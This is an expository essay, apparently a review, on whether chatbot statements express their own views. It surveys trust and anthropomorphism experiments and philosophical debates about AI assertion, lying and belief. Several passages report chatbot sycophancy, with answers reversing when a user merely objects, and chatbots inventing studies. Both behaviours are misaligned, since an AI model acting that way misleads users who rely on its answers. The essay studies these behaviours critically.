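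Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised ratings of human-likeness by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, while competence had no detectable effect. Competence raised trust by 2.3 points, however, and warmth by only 0.6. Both kinds of empathy made the chatbot seem more human, but only cognitive empathy increased trust, by about half a point. Nearly all of these gains came between the minimal and medium levels, so adding more warmth to a chatbot that is already friendly may do little.

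The trust result partly reflects participants' good sense, since the researchers had instructed the least competent versions to be incompetent. Each participant also encountered nine versions in a row, which probably made their differences more noticeable than they would be to someone who uses a single chatbot.

Kadambi and colleagues didn't ask whether a warm chatbot's "I think" sounds more like a real opinion, as it might if people expect human-like things to have opinions. The closest they came was to vary the topic, since people exchange opinions about relationships more than about biology. They report that personal topics made the chatbot seem more human-like, but the evidence is weak. Topic explained little of the variation in ratings, and no difference between two topics remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

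### What people hear beforehand

People come to a chatbot with ideas from advertisements, news and films. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, tested how a short video affects those ideas. They recruited 470 people with little knowledge of AI. Some watched no video, and the rest watched one of three, each under five minutes. The videos presented language models as machines that predict the next word, as tools for getting tasks done, or as companions that understand and care about people. These three descriptions correspond to Dennett's three ways of predicting a system. Participants then rated how capable models are of 40 things, such as remembering and feeling tired.

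The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76 out of 7, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Nine months later, the researchers found the same effect in a second study with 604 people. The effect is reliable, but modest for a video whose narrator called models "social and intelligent beings".

Both studies included "holding beliefs" among the abilities participants rated. In the first study, the ratings grouped it with having free will, thoughts, intentions and self-awareness, while "knowing things" was grouped with reasoning, remembering, computing and intelligence. In the second study, the group that included "holding beliefs" averaged about 2.2 out of 7, and the group that included "knowing things" averaged 5.2. Many philosophers would find this odd, because they hold that nobody can know something without believing it. Participants may have meant that a chatbot knows things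 as an encyclopedia does, by containing them. Or "holding beliefs" may have made them think of religious and political convictions.

When researchers ask outright, people mostly say that models don't have beliefs, but they may still interpret a particular answer as the model's own view. The students in Nass's experiments were polite to a computer and later denied it. Likewise, someone who gives models a low rating for holding beliefs may ask a chatbot why it opposes rent control.

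The videos also had little effect on behavior. In the second study, participants answered factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta 74% to 77% of the time, whichever video they had seen. In the first study, the tool video produced the highest trust ratings and the companion video the lowest. Inie (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, found no overall effect on trust when 954 people read human-like or neutral descriptions of fictional AI products.

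Telling people about a chatbot's motives has more effect, at least in a more personal setting. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023), 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for up to half an hour. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot*, the researchers told one group that it was an ordinary text-completion program without motives, another that its training had given it empathy, and a third that it was manipulative and would be nice to them only to sell a service. The chatbot was the same for all three groups. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of those told it had empathy thought it was caring and 79% of those told it had no motives thought it was neutral, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative believed that. People who expected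 it to care also rated its advice as more effective.

The third group's result is a problem for a simple version of truth-default theory, which predicts that the warning would stop people from presuming honesty. More than half the group weren't convinced by the warning, and they were right, since the chatbot wasn't trying to sell anything. They may have checked its replies for signs of manipulation, as Sperber and colleagues' account of vigilance would predict, and found none.

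People's expectations also changed the conversation. Half of the participants used a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early large language model, and half used a version of ELIZA. People who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more warmly, and the GPT-3 version answered more warmly in return. Scientific American reports no such effect with ELIZA. Expectations about a chatbot's opinions could work the same way. A user who has heard that a chatbot is left-wing might word a question about rent control accordingly, and the wording could push the answer to the left, which would seem to confirm what the user had heard.

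### Four hard cases

In some situations a user who knows all about these cues would still have to think about whose view an answer expresses.

Suppose a user asks for a persuasive essay against rent control and the chatbot writes, "I believe rent control has failed every city that tried it." The user asked for that position, so the sentence isn't evidence of which side the model would take unprompted. Behavior that the request doesn't explain, such as an unrequested caveat or a much stronger essay for one side than for the other, is more informative because it might reflect a tendency of the model.

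People often fail to make this allowance for human writers. In 1967 the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays about Fidel Castro. Even when the students knew that the writers had no choice of side, they thought the writers of pro-Castro essays favored him more than the writers of anti-Castro essays did. None of the chatbot experiments described above repeated this with a requested essay. Chatbot essays also reach people who never saw the request. If the user posts one online, a sentence that was performative between user and chatbot looks like an ordinary assertion, and readers may well take it as the user's own.

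Users are less likely to mistake a chatbot's lines in a role-play for its own views if they set up the role-play themselves. A tenant who asks a chatbot to play her landlord, so that she can rehearse a negotiation, knows that "I can't afford to fix the boiler" isn't a factual claim. She might still pick up a false belief from a line like "The law gives me 60 days to repair it", because landlords in role-plays can be wrong about the law, just as real ones can. She should step outside the role-play and ask about the law directly.

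It is harder to tell whether an answer should count as the model's own view when someone other than the user has written its character. For example, a company can give a companion chatbot a name, a backstory and opinions about housing. Users who don't know this haven't agreed to a pretence, so the chatbot's statements aren't performative in the way a stage actor's are. Users who do know can reasonably treat the opinions as part of the character the company chose. Pataranutaporn and colleagues come closest to testing this. They told people what the chatbot's character was, and most of those told it was caring accepted that description. But they presented the character as a fact, so their results don't show how people treat statements they know belong to a role.

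When a chatbot cites sources, it presents its claims as other people's. If it writes that rent controls lead to worse maintenance and links to Kholodilin's review, the user can reasonably infer that the review reports this, provided the link works and the summary is fair. But the model still chooses the sources and draws any overall conclusion from them. "The evidence is mostly negative" may be as much a judgment as "I think it mostly backfires", even though it sounds less like one.

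Many users don't check the sources a chatbot cites. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants clicked on at least one link in roughly a third of cases, but in about two thirds they said they had based their final answer on their own reading of the linked sources. Some may have counted reading the list of links, and one explained that if a link's title agreed with the AI, "I assumed it was the right answer." This suggests that citations can reassure people who haven't read the sources. The experiment doesn't show whether citations make an answer sound less like the chatbot's own view, because every AI answer came with links. An earlier experiment, on which Chen and colleagues based their second study, did add and remove sources, but participants were asked about the right answer and the quality of the response, not about whose claim it was.

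The last case is an opinion that reverses. The chatbot says that rent control mostly backfires, the user replies "Are you sure? I think it works", and the chatbot now agrees that it works. A person who did this might have reconsidered or might just want to avoid an argument, which in a chatbot corresponds to sycophancy. If the user gave a new argument, she can judge it for herself. If she only expressed disagreement, what she should conclude depends on how often the chatbot reverses when its first answer was wrong, compared with when it was right. If it reverses 60% of the time when wrong and 20% of the time when right, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the reversal is evidence that the first answer was wrong. If it reverses 60% of the time in both cases, the ratio is 1. The reversal is then no evidence about rent control, and the user should return to what she concluded from the first answer.

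Users don't know these rates, but they can run a rough test by asking the same question in two conversations and objecting from opposite sides. A chatbot that gives way both times is following the user. Few people are likely to try this. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) points out that commercial chatbots typically show only one answer to each prompt, so users don't see how much the answers vary.

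Chen and colleagues tested something similar by planting contradictions in half of Theta's answers, such as saying that divers can visit a sunken city and then that diving there is banned. Participants agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the contradictory ones, and those who had seen the machine video agreed with only 57% of the contradictory ones. So people notice when a chatbot contradicts itself, and rely on it less. But these contradictions appeared within a single answer, without any challenge from the user.

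On Dennett's account, contradictions should also make people attribute fewer beliefs to a chatbot. Among participants who had seen the companion or tool video, those who rated models after working with Theta rated abilities like knowing and reasoning lower than those who rated them before. Chen and colleagues found no such drop for the group of abilities that includes holding beliefs. This is only weak evidence against Dennett's account, because those ratings were already near the bottom of the scale.

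## Whether a chatbot can be sincere or lie

Most people who rate language models say that the models don't hold beliefs. If they're right, a chatbot can neither lie nor be sincere, because it has no belief for its words to contradict or match. But people readily say that a machine has lied, at least when they read about one in a story. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to say this, partly because they disagree about whether a chatbot can assert anything.

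### The robot receptionist

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, gave 333 US adults a short story about Ken, the receptionist at a London hotel. Some read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others read that he was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. A guest asks to speak to the manager, Mary. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want to be interrupted, so he tells the guest she isn't in the hotel. In one version she is in her office, so his answer is false. In the other she has just gone out without Ken knowing, so his answer is true by accident.

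| | Human, false answer | Robot, false answer | Human, true answer | Robot, true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ken lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Ken intended to deceive the guest | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |

(The percentages for intention follow from the regression results that Kneer reports.)

When the answer was false, people judged the robot and the human almost identically. When it was true, fewer people said the robot had lied than said the human had, but the gap wasn't statistically significant. Only 143 people read those versions, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. The gap in judgments of intention to deceive was significant. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants blamed the robot about as much as the human, and blamed both less when the answer happened to be true.

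Most participants therefore thought that a speaker can lie by saying something true if the speaker believes it is false. This fits most earlier research on human speakers. Researchers who build lie detectors for models use a similar definition. *Did you lie?* (2026), for example, counts a statement as a lie if the model believed it was false, even if it was true.

But Kneer told participants what Ken thinks, so they didn't have to decide whether a robot can think anything. Readers of "Little Red Riding Hood" can likewise agree that the wolf lied about being the grandmother without believing that real wolves can lie. The experiment shows that people will say a machine lied once they've been told what it believes, but not that they would attribute the belief themselves. The answers about intention are better evidence, because the story never mentions an intention to deceive. Still, participants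 could have inferred one from the story, since a receptionist has few other reasons to say the opposite of what he thinks.

The experiment also predates ChatGPT. Participants had to imagine an advanced robot, and some may have pictured one from a film. People who have since seen chatbots invent facts might call the same behavior a malfunction. A better test would show people a real chatbot's false answer, for example about how much notice a landlord must give, and ask whether it was a lie, a mistake or neither. HERA's *NIHAI*, which describes Kneer's current research project, lists several studies in preparation that compare the norms of assertion for chatbots and people.

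The result on blame may depend on the question. Kneer asked only how much blame Ken deserved, so participants could not blame whoever built him. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) describes a study where people usually blamed third parties, such as developers, for robot deception they found unacceptable.

### Does the robot know, or "know"?

People might say that a robot lied, or knew something, only as a figure of speech. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested this with 513 people and a story about a potato farm. In the story, Jarvis (an employee, a company or a robot, depending on the version) uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Some participants read that Jarvis knew about the pollution, and others that Jarvis didn't. They then rated how far they agreed with four statements, shown on one screen: Jarvis knew, Jarvis "knew" (in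 quotation marks), Jarvis had information, and Jarvis was aware.

Stuart and Kneer found no sign that people preferred the quotation marks or "had information" more when Jarvis was a robot, as they should if they attribute knowledge to robots only loosely. The wording made about as much difference for the robot as for the employee and the company. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people were unwilling to treat the robot's knowledge as merely metaphorical.

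"Refused" is too strong a word, because participants could agree with all four statements. Anyone who knows about pollution also has information about it, so participants didn't have to choose between literal and metaphorical knowledge. They had also read that the robot knew, just as Kneer's participants had read what Ken thought.

Another of Stuart and Kneer's results suggests that people take a robot's knowledge less seriously when the stakes are high. In the versions where a dry season left the fertilizer undiluted and many people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company, and less than they blamed it when nobody fell ill. They also attributed less knowledge to the robot than to the employee, although they had read in both cases that Jarvis knew. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when people are harmed, participants want to find a human who can answer for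 it.

### The argument that chatbots cannot assert

Kneer argues that whether robots really have intentions hardly matters in practice, because people's own ideas about minds determine how they treat robots. That may be right about how people will react to a chatbot's false answer. But people's ideas about chatbots can be wrong, just as people were wrong when they called whales fish. Whether a chatbot's "I think" could be sincere depends on what chatbots are like as well as on how people use the word "lie".

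Many philosophers think that it couldn't be. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To assert something, a speaker needs certain capacities. Depending on the philosopher, these are the capacity to have beliefs, to intend to communicate, or to be held responsible for what one says.
2. Chatbots lack these capacities.
3. So nothing a chatbot writes is an assertion.
4. Only an assertion can be sincere or a lie.
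5. So a chatbot can neither be sincere nor lie.

In a lecture on whether machines can assert things, Schlangen (2025) sets out an argument based on personhood: assertion requires a person, language models aren't persons, so they don't assert. The lecture also shows that the argument can be reversed, since someone who is sure that models assert things could keep the first premise and conclude that models are persons. The argument is therefore convincing only if its premises are more certain than the impression that chatbots make claims.

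*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives reasons to take seriously the impression that chatbots make assertions. One is that part of a chatbot's job is to inform people, who wouldn't use it as they do if it rarely succeeded. Another is that chatbots seem to use words both to tell stories and to make claims. If a user asks for a short story in which rent control ruins a city, nobody complains that the city doesn't exist. But if the user asks for evidence and the chatbot invents a study, people say that it has "hallucinated", and this complaint makes sense only if the chatbot presented the study as real.

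Their last reason is that chatbots behave much like people who assert things. They can defend a claim, explain it, and withdraw it when someone shows that it's wrong, and they mostly avoid contradicting it in the next sentence. Withdrawing a claim is weaker evidence when the chatbot is sycophantic, since it will also do so just because the user disagrees.

#### Belief

To assert something, a speaker is usually thought to need the ability to believe or disbelieve it. The speaker doesn't have to believe it, since liars make assertions too. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that the concept of assertion is tied to deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes. He therefore thought that a machine's "assertions" belonged in heavy quotation marks.

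Today's chatbots can argue either side of a question on request, such as whether rent control is a good policy, but they may have no belief for either argument to contradict. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of models' honesty, similarly notes that a model with no beliefs can't lie under the standard definition of lying.

Williams and Bayne reply that having beliefs may be a matter of degree. People hesitate over whether a baby has beliefs, or whether a delusion counts as one, and the right answer may be "in between". Williams and Bayne also cite experiments on models' internal activity that suggest the models have states somewhat like beliefs. If they are right, a chatbot could partly meet this requirement.

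#### Intention

If ants happened to trace "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand, they wouldn't be asserting anything, because they wouldn't mean anything by it. Paul Grice proposed a demanding account in 1957 of what a speaker must intend. On his account, a friend who tells you that rent control backfires intends you to believe it, to recognise that she wants you to believe it, and to believe it partly for that reason.

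A speaker needs some grasp of other minds to have intentions like these. Williams and Bayne cite tests from 2023 and 2024 in which models reasoned unreliably about other people's beliefs, though those models are now old. They reply more convincingly that the requirement may exclude too many speakers. Children under three arguably can't form such layered intentions, and adults may not form them in much everyday talk. Both could meet a simpler requirement, such as some sensitivity to what the listener knows and needs to know, and chatbots might meet it too.

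#### Responsibility

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for being able to make assertions, and say little about inner states. A system's outputs must have a *descriptive function*, roughly meaning that they are supposed to be true or informative, and others must be able to *sanction* the system when it breaks the rules of assertion. A model that has only been pre-trained fails the first requirement, because its output is just supposed to be a likely continuation of the text. Post-training for correctness may change that, but they argue that the resulting model still can't be sanctioned.

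Williams and Bayne argue that sanctioning a speaker works only if listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of a chatbot's record, and post-training adjusts a model in response to people's ratings. But a chatbot has no interests that a bad reputation could damage. Butlin and Viebahn compare a chatbot to a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer adjusts in response to complaints, but nobody would say that it makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it.

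The last condition may be too strict. A dying man can still assert that he buried the money under the shed, even though a bad reputation can no longer hurt him. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he still cares about things and is the kind of being that others can sanction. But then caring matters more than credibility, and it isn't obvious why a speaker must care about anything to make a claim about rents.

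Other philosophers require a speaker to understand the rules of assertion. Models seem to have some grasp of these rules. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested which statements models thought a fictional speaker, Robin, could make. Nearly all the models answered that she could assert that a skywalk was unsafe if she believed it, even if her evidence suggested otherwise. This fits the rule that people should assert only what they believe. However, just as someone can know the rules of chess without playing, a model can know this rule without having the beliefs it would need to follow it.

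### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne think that both sides have good arguments, and that it is a mistake to expect a yes or no answer. They compare chatbots to young children. A toddler whose father asks what she did today might say "zoo!" This looks like a claim that she went to the zoo, but she may only half understand the word, she can't reason much about what her father believes, and nobody holds her to what she says. Williams and Bayne argue that she and the chatbot both make *proto-assertions*, which have only some of the features of assertion, or have them only to a limited degree.

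They don't claim that chatbots and toddlers fall short of full assertion in the same ways. A chatbot probably understands many concepts better than a toddler, and its behavior fits the rules of assertion more closely. They still find it plausible that toddlers are closer to full assertion overall.

One objection is that speech acts don't come in degrees. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel argue that someone has either made a promise or a bet or hasn't. Williams and Bayne find it more plausible that children learn to assert gradually than that they suddenly begin on a particular day. Another objection is that if having only some of a speaker's features is enough, the self-cleaning thermometer might also count. Williams and Bayne answer that the thermometer can't defend its readings, switch between stating and storytelling, or represent anything in a belief-like way, and that it would seem more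 like a speaker if it could do these things.

Parents treat a toddler's "zoo!" as a claim partly because she will soon be a full speaker, and treating her as one helps her become one. A user who treats a chatbot's answer as a claim isn't raising the chatbot. The comparison with children therefore works better as a description of what chatbots can do than as a reason to treat them as we treat children.

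If a chatbot only proto-asserts that rent control mostly backfires, its sincerity also comes in degrees. It would then make sense to trust it the way adults trust young children. A father may believe his daughter when she says she went to the zoo but not when she says one of the animals was a dinosaur, and he corrects her when she is wrong. Marsili, a philosopher who studies lying and assertion, proposes a different compromise, that there are several legitimate conceptions of assertion and machines satisfy them to different degrees. This would explain why the same person can feel both that a chatbot told her something and that it didn't.

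### A guarantee with nobody behind it

Someone who denies that chatbots assert things still has to explain what a chatbot is doing when it produces a sentence like "I think it mostly backfires", and how people can learn anything from such sentences.

According to the *assurance theory* of testimony, a speaker who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth as well as passing on information, and so offers you a kind of guarantee. An article about ChatGPT in The Conversation illustrates this with a person who says that it's raining. If you later learn that she was only guessing, you may feel let down even if it was raining, because her guarantee was empty. Other theories of testimony require only that the listener has reason to think the speaker reliable, or no reason to doubt her, and not that the listener trusts her.

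The article argues that ChatGPT can't take responsibility for what it says, so it offers no guarantee. On this view, the user who asked about rent control has no extra reason to believe the answer just because the chatbot "told" him. He can rely on the chatbot as far as its track record justifies, as the tenant does with her rent calculator, but he would be mistaken to feel betrayed if the answer is wrong.

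The article also concludes that ChatGPT can state falsehoods but can't lie. ChatGPT's lack of responsibility alone doesn't show that it can't lie. A four-year-old who eats a biscuit and then denies it is lying, though no one holds her responsible as they would an adult. If a chatbot can't lie, it's more likely because it has no belief to contradict or no intention to deceive.

### Bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. A bullshitter's claims may be true, but he doesn't care whether they are, whereas a liar cares what the truth is because he wants to hide it. Frankfurt, quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, explains that the bullshitter doesn't necessarily deceive people about the facts or his beliefs, but he does hide what he is trying to do.

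Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that "bullshit" describes ChatGPT's false claims better than "lies" or "hallucinations" does, because developers design ChatGPT to produce text that looks as if it could be true, and it can't itself be concerned with truth. They distinguish soft bullshit from hard bullshit. Humphries explains in a talk about the paper, *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, that soft bullshit is anything produced without regard for the truth, while hard bullshit also involves an attempt to deceive people about what the speaker is doing. Soft bullshit requires no intentions, so a chatbot can produce it even if it has no mind.

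On this account, "I think it mostly backfires" is soft bullshit even though it's a defensible summary of the research, because the chatbot wrote it without regard for whether it was true and would have written something equally smooth if it were false. The user shouldn't trust the statement, however confident it sounds, and should rely on it only after checking the claim elsewhere.

But the definition covers too much. A pocket calculator doesn't care about the truth either, and nobody calls its answers bullshit. Its makers designed it to give true answers, and developers also train chatbots for accuracy, though with less success. If Butlin and Viebahn are right that such training can give a model's outputs a descriptive function, then the process that produced the answer was partly aimed at truth, even if the chatbot had no regard for it. The label fits a model best straight after pre-training,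 and less well the more its later training rewards getting facts right. Whether or not the label fits, finding out how often a chatbot is wrong about rents requires testing it.

### A character's line

*Role-Play with Large Language Models*, by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, attributes a chatbot's apparent lies, like its apparent beliefs, to a character that the model plays. Similarly, an actor playing Iago isn't lying when Iago lies to Othello.

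In the simple version of the account, the model plays a single character, the helpful assistant, and that character thinks rent control mostly backfires. In a subtler version, the model maintains many possible characters at once. A sceptical economist and a tenants' campaigner might both fit the conversation until the word "backfires" makes the campaigner much less likely. The model then continues with the characters that still fit. So the answer can be sincere within the role, though the character may not have had a settled view before giving it.

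On this account, if post-training has produced a consistently honest and well-informed character, its statements will often be true, much as a novelist who has researched the law can write a lawyer whose advice is sound. A user can trust the character in that sense, but this doesn't show that anything behind the character endorses the advice. However expert the character sounds, its advice about housing is limited by the model's knowledge.

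The theatre comparison also fails when the user hasn't agreed to a pretence. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to sign a lease wants real advice, and can lose money if that advice is wrong.

### A game the user plays

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues instead that the user is the one pretending. Many philosophical theories hold that words have meaning only if whoever produces them intends to communicate, follows the conventions of a language, or has the right causal connection to what the words refer to. Mallory thinks that chatbots meet none of these conditions, so their output is literally meaningless. But it is meaningful within a game of make-believe in which the user imagines that a character wrote it. The text is a prop in this game, like a banana that an actor uses as a dagger.

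Mallory uses this to defend Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked him to leave the room while she typed to ELIZA. If she had really believed the program was an intelligent being, she should also have believed she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and worried about turning the computer off at night. There is no sign that she did, so it's more charitable to suppose she was absorbed in a game, as a theatregoer can cry at a death on stage, and wanted privacy for it.

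People can learn facts from make-believe. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is. Mallory thinks that people use calculators in a similar way. They "ask" for a sum, the calculator "answers", and they can trust the result because it is reliably correct. On this account, the user who asks a chatbot about rent control pretends to ask an expert, and the answer is sincere only within that pretence. He can still trust it as he would trust an instrument, as far as it is reliable.

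Williams and Bayne object that Mallory recognises no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, only that the chatbot is a more convincing prop. They think chatbots are closer to human speakers. Mallory's account also fits some users better than others. Mallory accepts that someone who argues online with a bot they take for a human isn't pretending. Many people who know they're using a chatbot might also deny that they're pretending when they ask about a rash or a lease. Mallory can answer that people rarely notice such pretence, as when they say a satnav "wants" them to turn left. But if neither what users do nor how they explain it can show whether they're pretending, fictionalism becomes hard to test.

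### The company's word

Finally, a chatbot's statements might belong to someone else. Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that responsibility for a machine's speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody. His example is a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour. The request she makes there is his. Philosophers call this *proxy assertion*. On this account, if a chatbot tells a user that rent control mostly backfires, the company behind it is making that claim and could be sincere or lying.

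Proxy assertion would justify trust in the full sense, because a company has a reputation to lose and can apologise or pay compensation. The idea fits some chatbots well. If a landlords' association builds a chatbot that gives housing advice and takes responsibility for its answers, a tenant can hold the association to them. Williams and Bayne discuss a similar case, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses all of them.

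The proxy account works badly for a general-purpose chatbot. Nobody at the company wrote or approved the sentence about rent control, and the same chatbot may tell the next user something different. The article in The Conversation quotes a warning on OpenAI's website that ChatGPT may be "inaccurate, untruthful, and otherwise misleading at times", so the company does not appear to endorse every answer. Williams and Bayne also report a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. If a chatbot is only a mouthpiece, like someone reading out a script, there has to be a script. If it is more like a spokesperson, who chooses the words, it makes its own claims about what the company thinks, and so needs the capacities that the proxy account was supposed to do without.

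A company can be responsible for a chatbot's answers without having asserted them, just as a carmaker is responsible for faulty brakes. According to HERA, Cristina Voinea and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that companies can bear responsibility for harm involving their chatbots because they keep meaningful control over them after release. A tenant who loses money by following a chatbot's bad advice may therefore have a complaint against the company even if nobody lied to her.

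Users may find it hard to direct a complaint about a chatbot's statement to the company behind it. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that people can't make sense of a conversation with a chatbot without attributing its statements to the chatbot itself. If so, people must either broaden their idea of responsibility to include chatbots or accept that chatbots' words aren't real speech, which would leave them without words for what chatbots do. But people may be able to attribute a statement to the chatbot and still hold the company responsible for it. For example, a customer can argue with the chatbot about what it said and then ask the company to cover the loss.

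## Whether a model has beliefs for its words to match

A user who takes a chatbot's statement "I think rent control mostly backfires" as a sincere view is mistaken if the model has nothing like a belief about rent control. Researchers can help determine whether it has one by testing how models behave, but the answer also depends on what beliefs are, which philosophers dispute.

### What a belief would have to do

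Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling a state inside a model a belief:

1. Accuracy: the state tends to match the facts. A model with beliefs about capital cities should get most of them right.
2. Coherence: the state fits with the model's other states. If the model represents Paris as the capital of France, it shouldn't also represent Lyon as the capital.
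3. Uniformity: the model represents truth in the same way across subjects, so a method that reads its beliefs about geography also works for housing.
4. Use: the state affects what the model does. If a user asks for the way to the French capital, the model gives directions to Paris.

Accuracy and coherence aren't enough to make an internal pattern a belief, because many patterns in a model's activity roughly obey the laws of probability, and they can't all be its beliefs. Coherence and uniformity also come in degrees, so a model might only partly qualify as having beliefs. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), proposes testing for belief through behavior alone, by checking whether the model consistently gives the same answer, or others that agree with it, when asked directly.

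*Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out a quick argument that models have beliefs, since they know that Paris is the capital of France and knowledge is a kind of belief. But a false belief is defective, and the states inside a model may not be subject to that standard. A model that continues a flat-earther's blog post with "the Earth is flat" has made a good prediction, though the sentence is false. Post-training for accuracy makes this worry less serious, as it does for assertion.

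### Machine, role-player or minimal agent

Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, compares three positions on whether models have mental states. People who hold the "mindless machines" view think models have none, often on the grounds that a model "just" predicts the next word. Shevlin replies that one kind of explanation doesn't rule out another. Nerve cells in the skin explain how a person detects heat, but the person still detects it. Likewise, a model could predict words and also have beliefs.

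Some mental states depend on how a system works inside. Shevlin calls nausea a *deep* state, because the word refers to particular bodily processes. Belief is *shallower*, because people usually attribute it from stable behavior. If a friend avoids meat and campaigns against animal farming, people conclude that he thinks eating meat is wrong without knowing anything about his brain. A chatbot is therefore a better candidate for beliefs than for nausea.

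The "mere roleplay" view allows people to talk about a chatbot's beliefs as they talk about those of a character in a novel. Shevlin objects that fictional characters make sense because the writers and actors behind them have real beliefs and intentions. If there are none behind a chatbot, something else must explain why treating it as a believer predicts its behavior so well. One possible explanation is that it combines patterns from its training text. Shevlin thinks this fits early models better than today's assistants, which keep a steady character while they search the web and take in new information. A defender of the roleplay view could reply that post-training made the character steady without giving it beliefs. But a character that takes in new information and acts on it already does much of what a believer does.

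On the third view, which Shevlin finds promising, models are "minimal cognitive agents" with states that are belief-like to some degree. Some human beliefs are borderline too. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't integrate this claim into their wider view of the world, and some philosophers place the delusion halfway between belief and imagination. A model can combine its states in reasoning, as people do with beliefs, but many of these states disappear when the conversation ends, and the model may feel nothing when it gives one up.

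Models would still not have beliefs under stricter theories, one of which requires that contrary evidence make the believer feel bad. The disagreement is partly about whether "belief" should name a mechanism in human minds or something broader that humans and models could share.

### Predicting a model's answers from one number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict their behavior. In one task, they gave each model a patient's details and asked it 16 questions about chronic kidney disease. They asked it to estimate how likely the patient was to have the disease in some questions, and to make a decision in others, such as whether to order a test or accept a bet.

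A model with a degree of belief should answer all of these consistently. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the patient has the disease. It should refuse a bet that wins two points if she has it and loses one if she doesn't, because it would lose 0.1 points on average. If the bet wins nine points instead, the model should accept. Smolin and Wilder described the chance of a "yes" to question $j$ as

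$$\log \frac{P(\text{yes}_j)}{1 - P(\text{yes}_j)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log \frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $z$ is the model's degree of belief, $\alpha_j$ reflects how readily it says yes to that question, and $\beta_j$ reflects how sharply its answer depends on the belief. They estimated $z$ from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

They did this for 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, forecasts of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is the werewolf. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking these models for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of using all their other answers. Weaker models were less predictable, and often said yes only at a higher probability when a choice was presented as a bet.

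These results are good evidence that capable models meet the conditions of coherence and use, at least on questions like these. But a medical risk calculator that could answer in 16 formats would pass the same test on questions about kidney disease. Shevlin answers a similar objection about chess computers by arguing that their "beliefs" concern only chess, while a model has belief-like states on almost every subject and can combine them. The questions in the experiment also had right answers, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model has an opinion on the merits of rent control.

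### Whose belief it would be

Suppose a chatbot tells one user that rent control backfires and another that it works. The model has contradicted itself if it is the one that holds these beliefs, but if each conversation has its own believer, the two believers disagree.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates for what might hold a chatbot's beliefs. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model itself, partly because it behaves differently from one context to another. A particular computer is also a poor candidate because one conversation may move between servers in New York, Texas and California, and one server handles many conversations. Many philosophers therefore favor the *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation. Chalmers prefers the *thread*, which continues even if the service switches to another model partway through.

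Jonathan Birch argues that none of these candidates lasts long enough to be a believer, because only the transcript and the similar parameters connect one step of the model's processing to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model carries forward far more than the transcript. In Llama 3 70B, for example, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. Birch could answer that the model computes all of this from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that the believer is a persona, either within one conversation or across every conversation where the model adopts it.

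Smolin and Wilder's experiments suggest that both the model and the conversation matter. They had two models reason about each case five separate times, then asked for probabilities several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. A model's answers in one conversation helped predict its answers in another, but usually less well than answers from the same conversation did.

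Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, investigated whether a persona has beliefs of its own. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. To look beyond what the models said, they used a *truth probe*, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. They scaled its output so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

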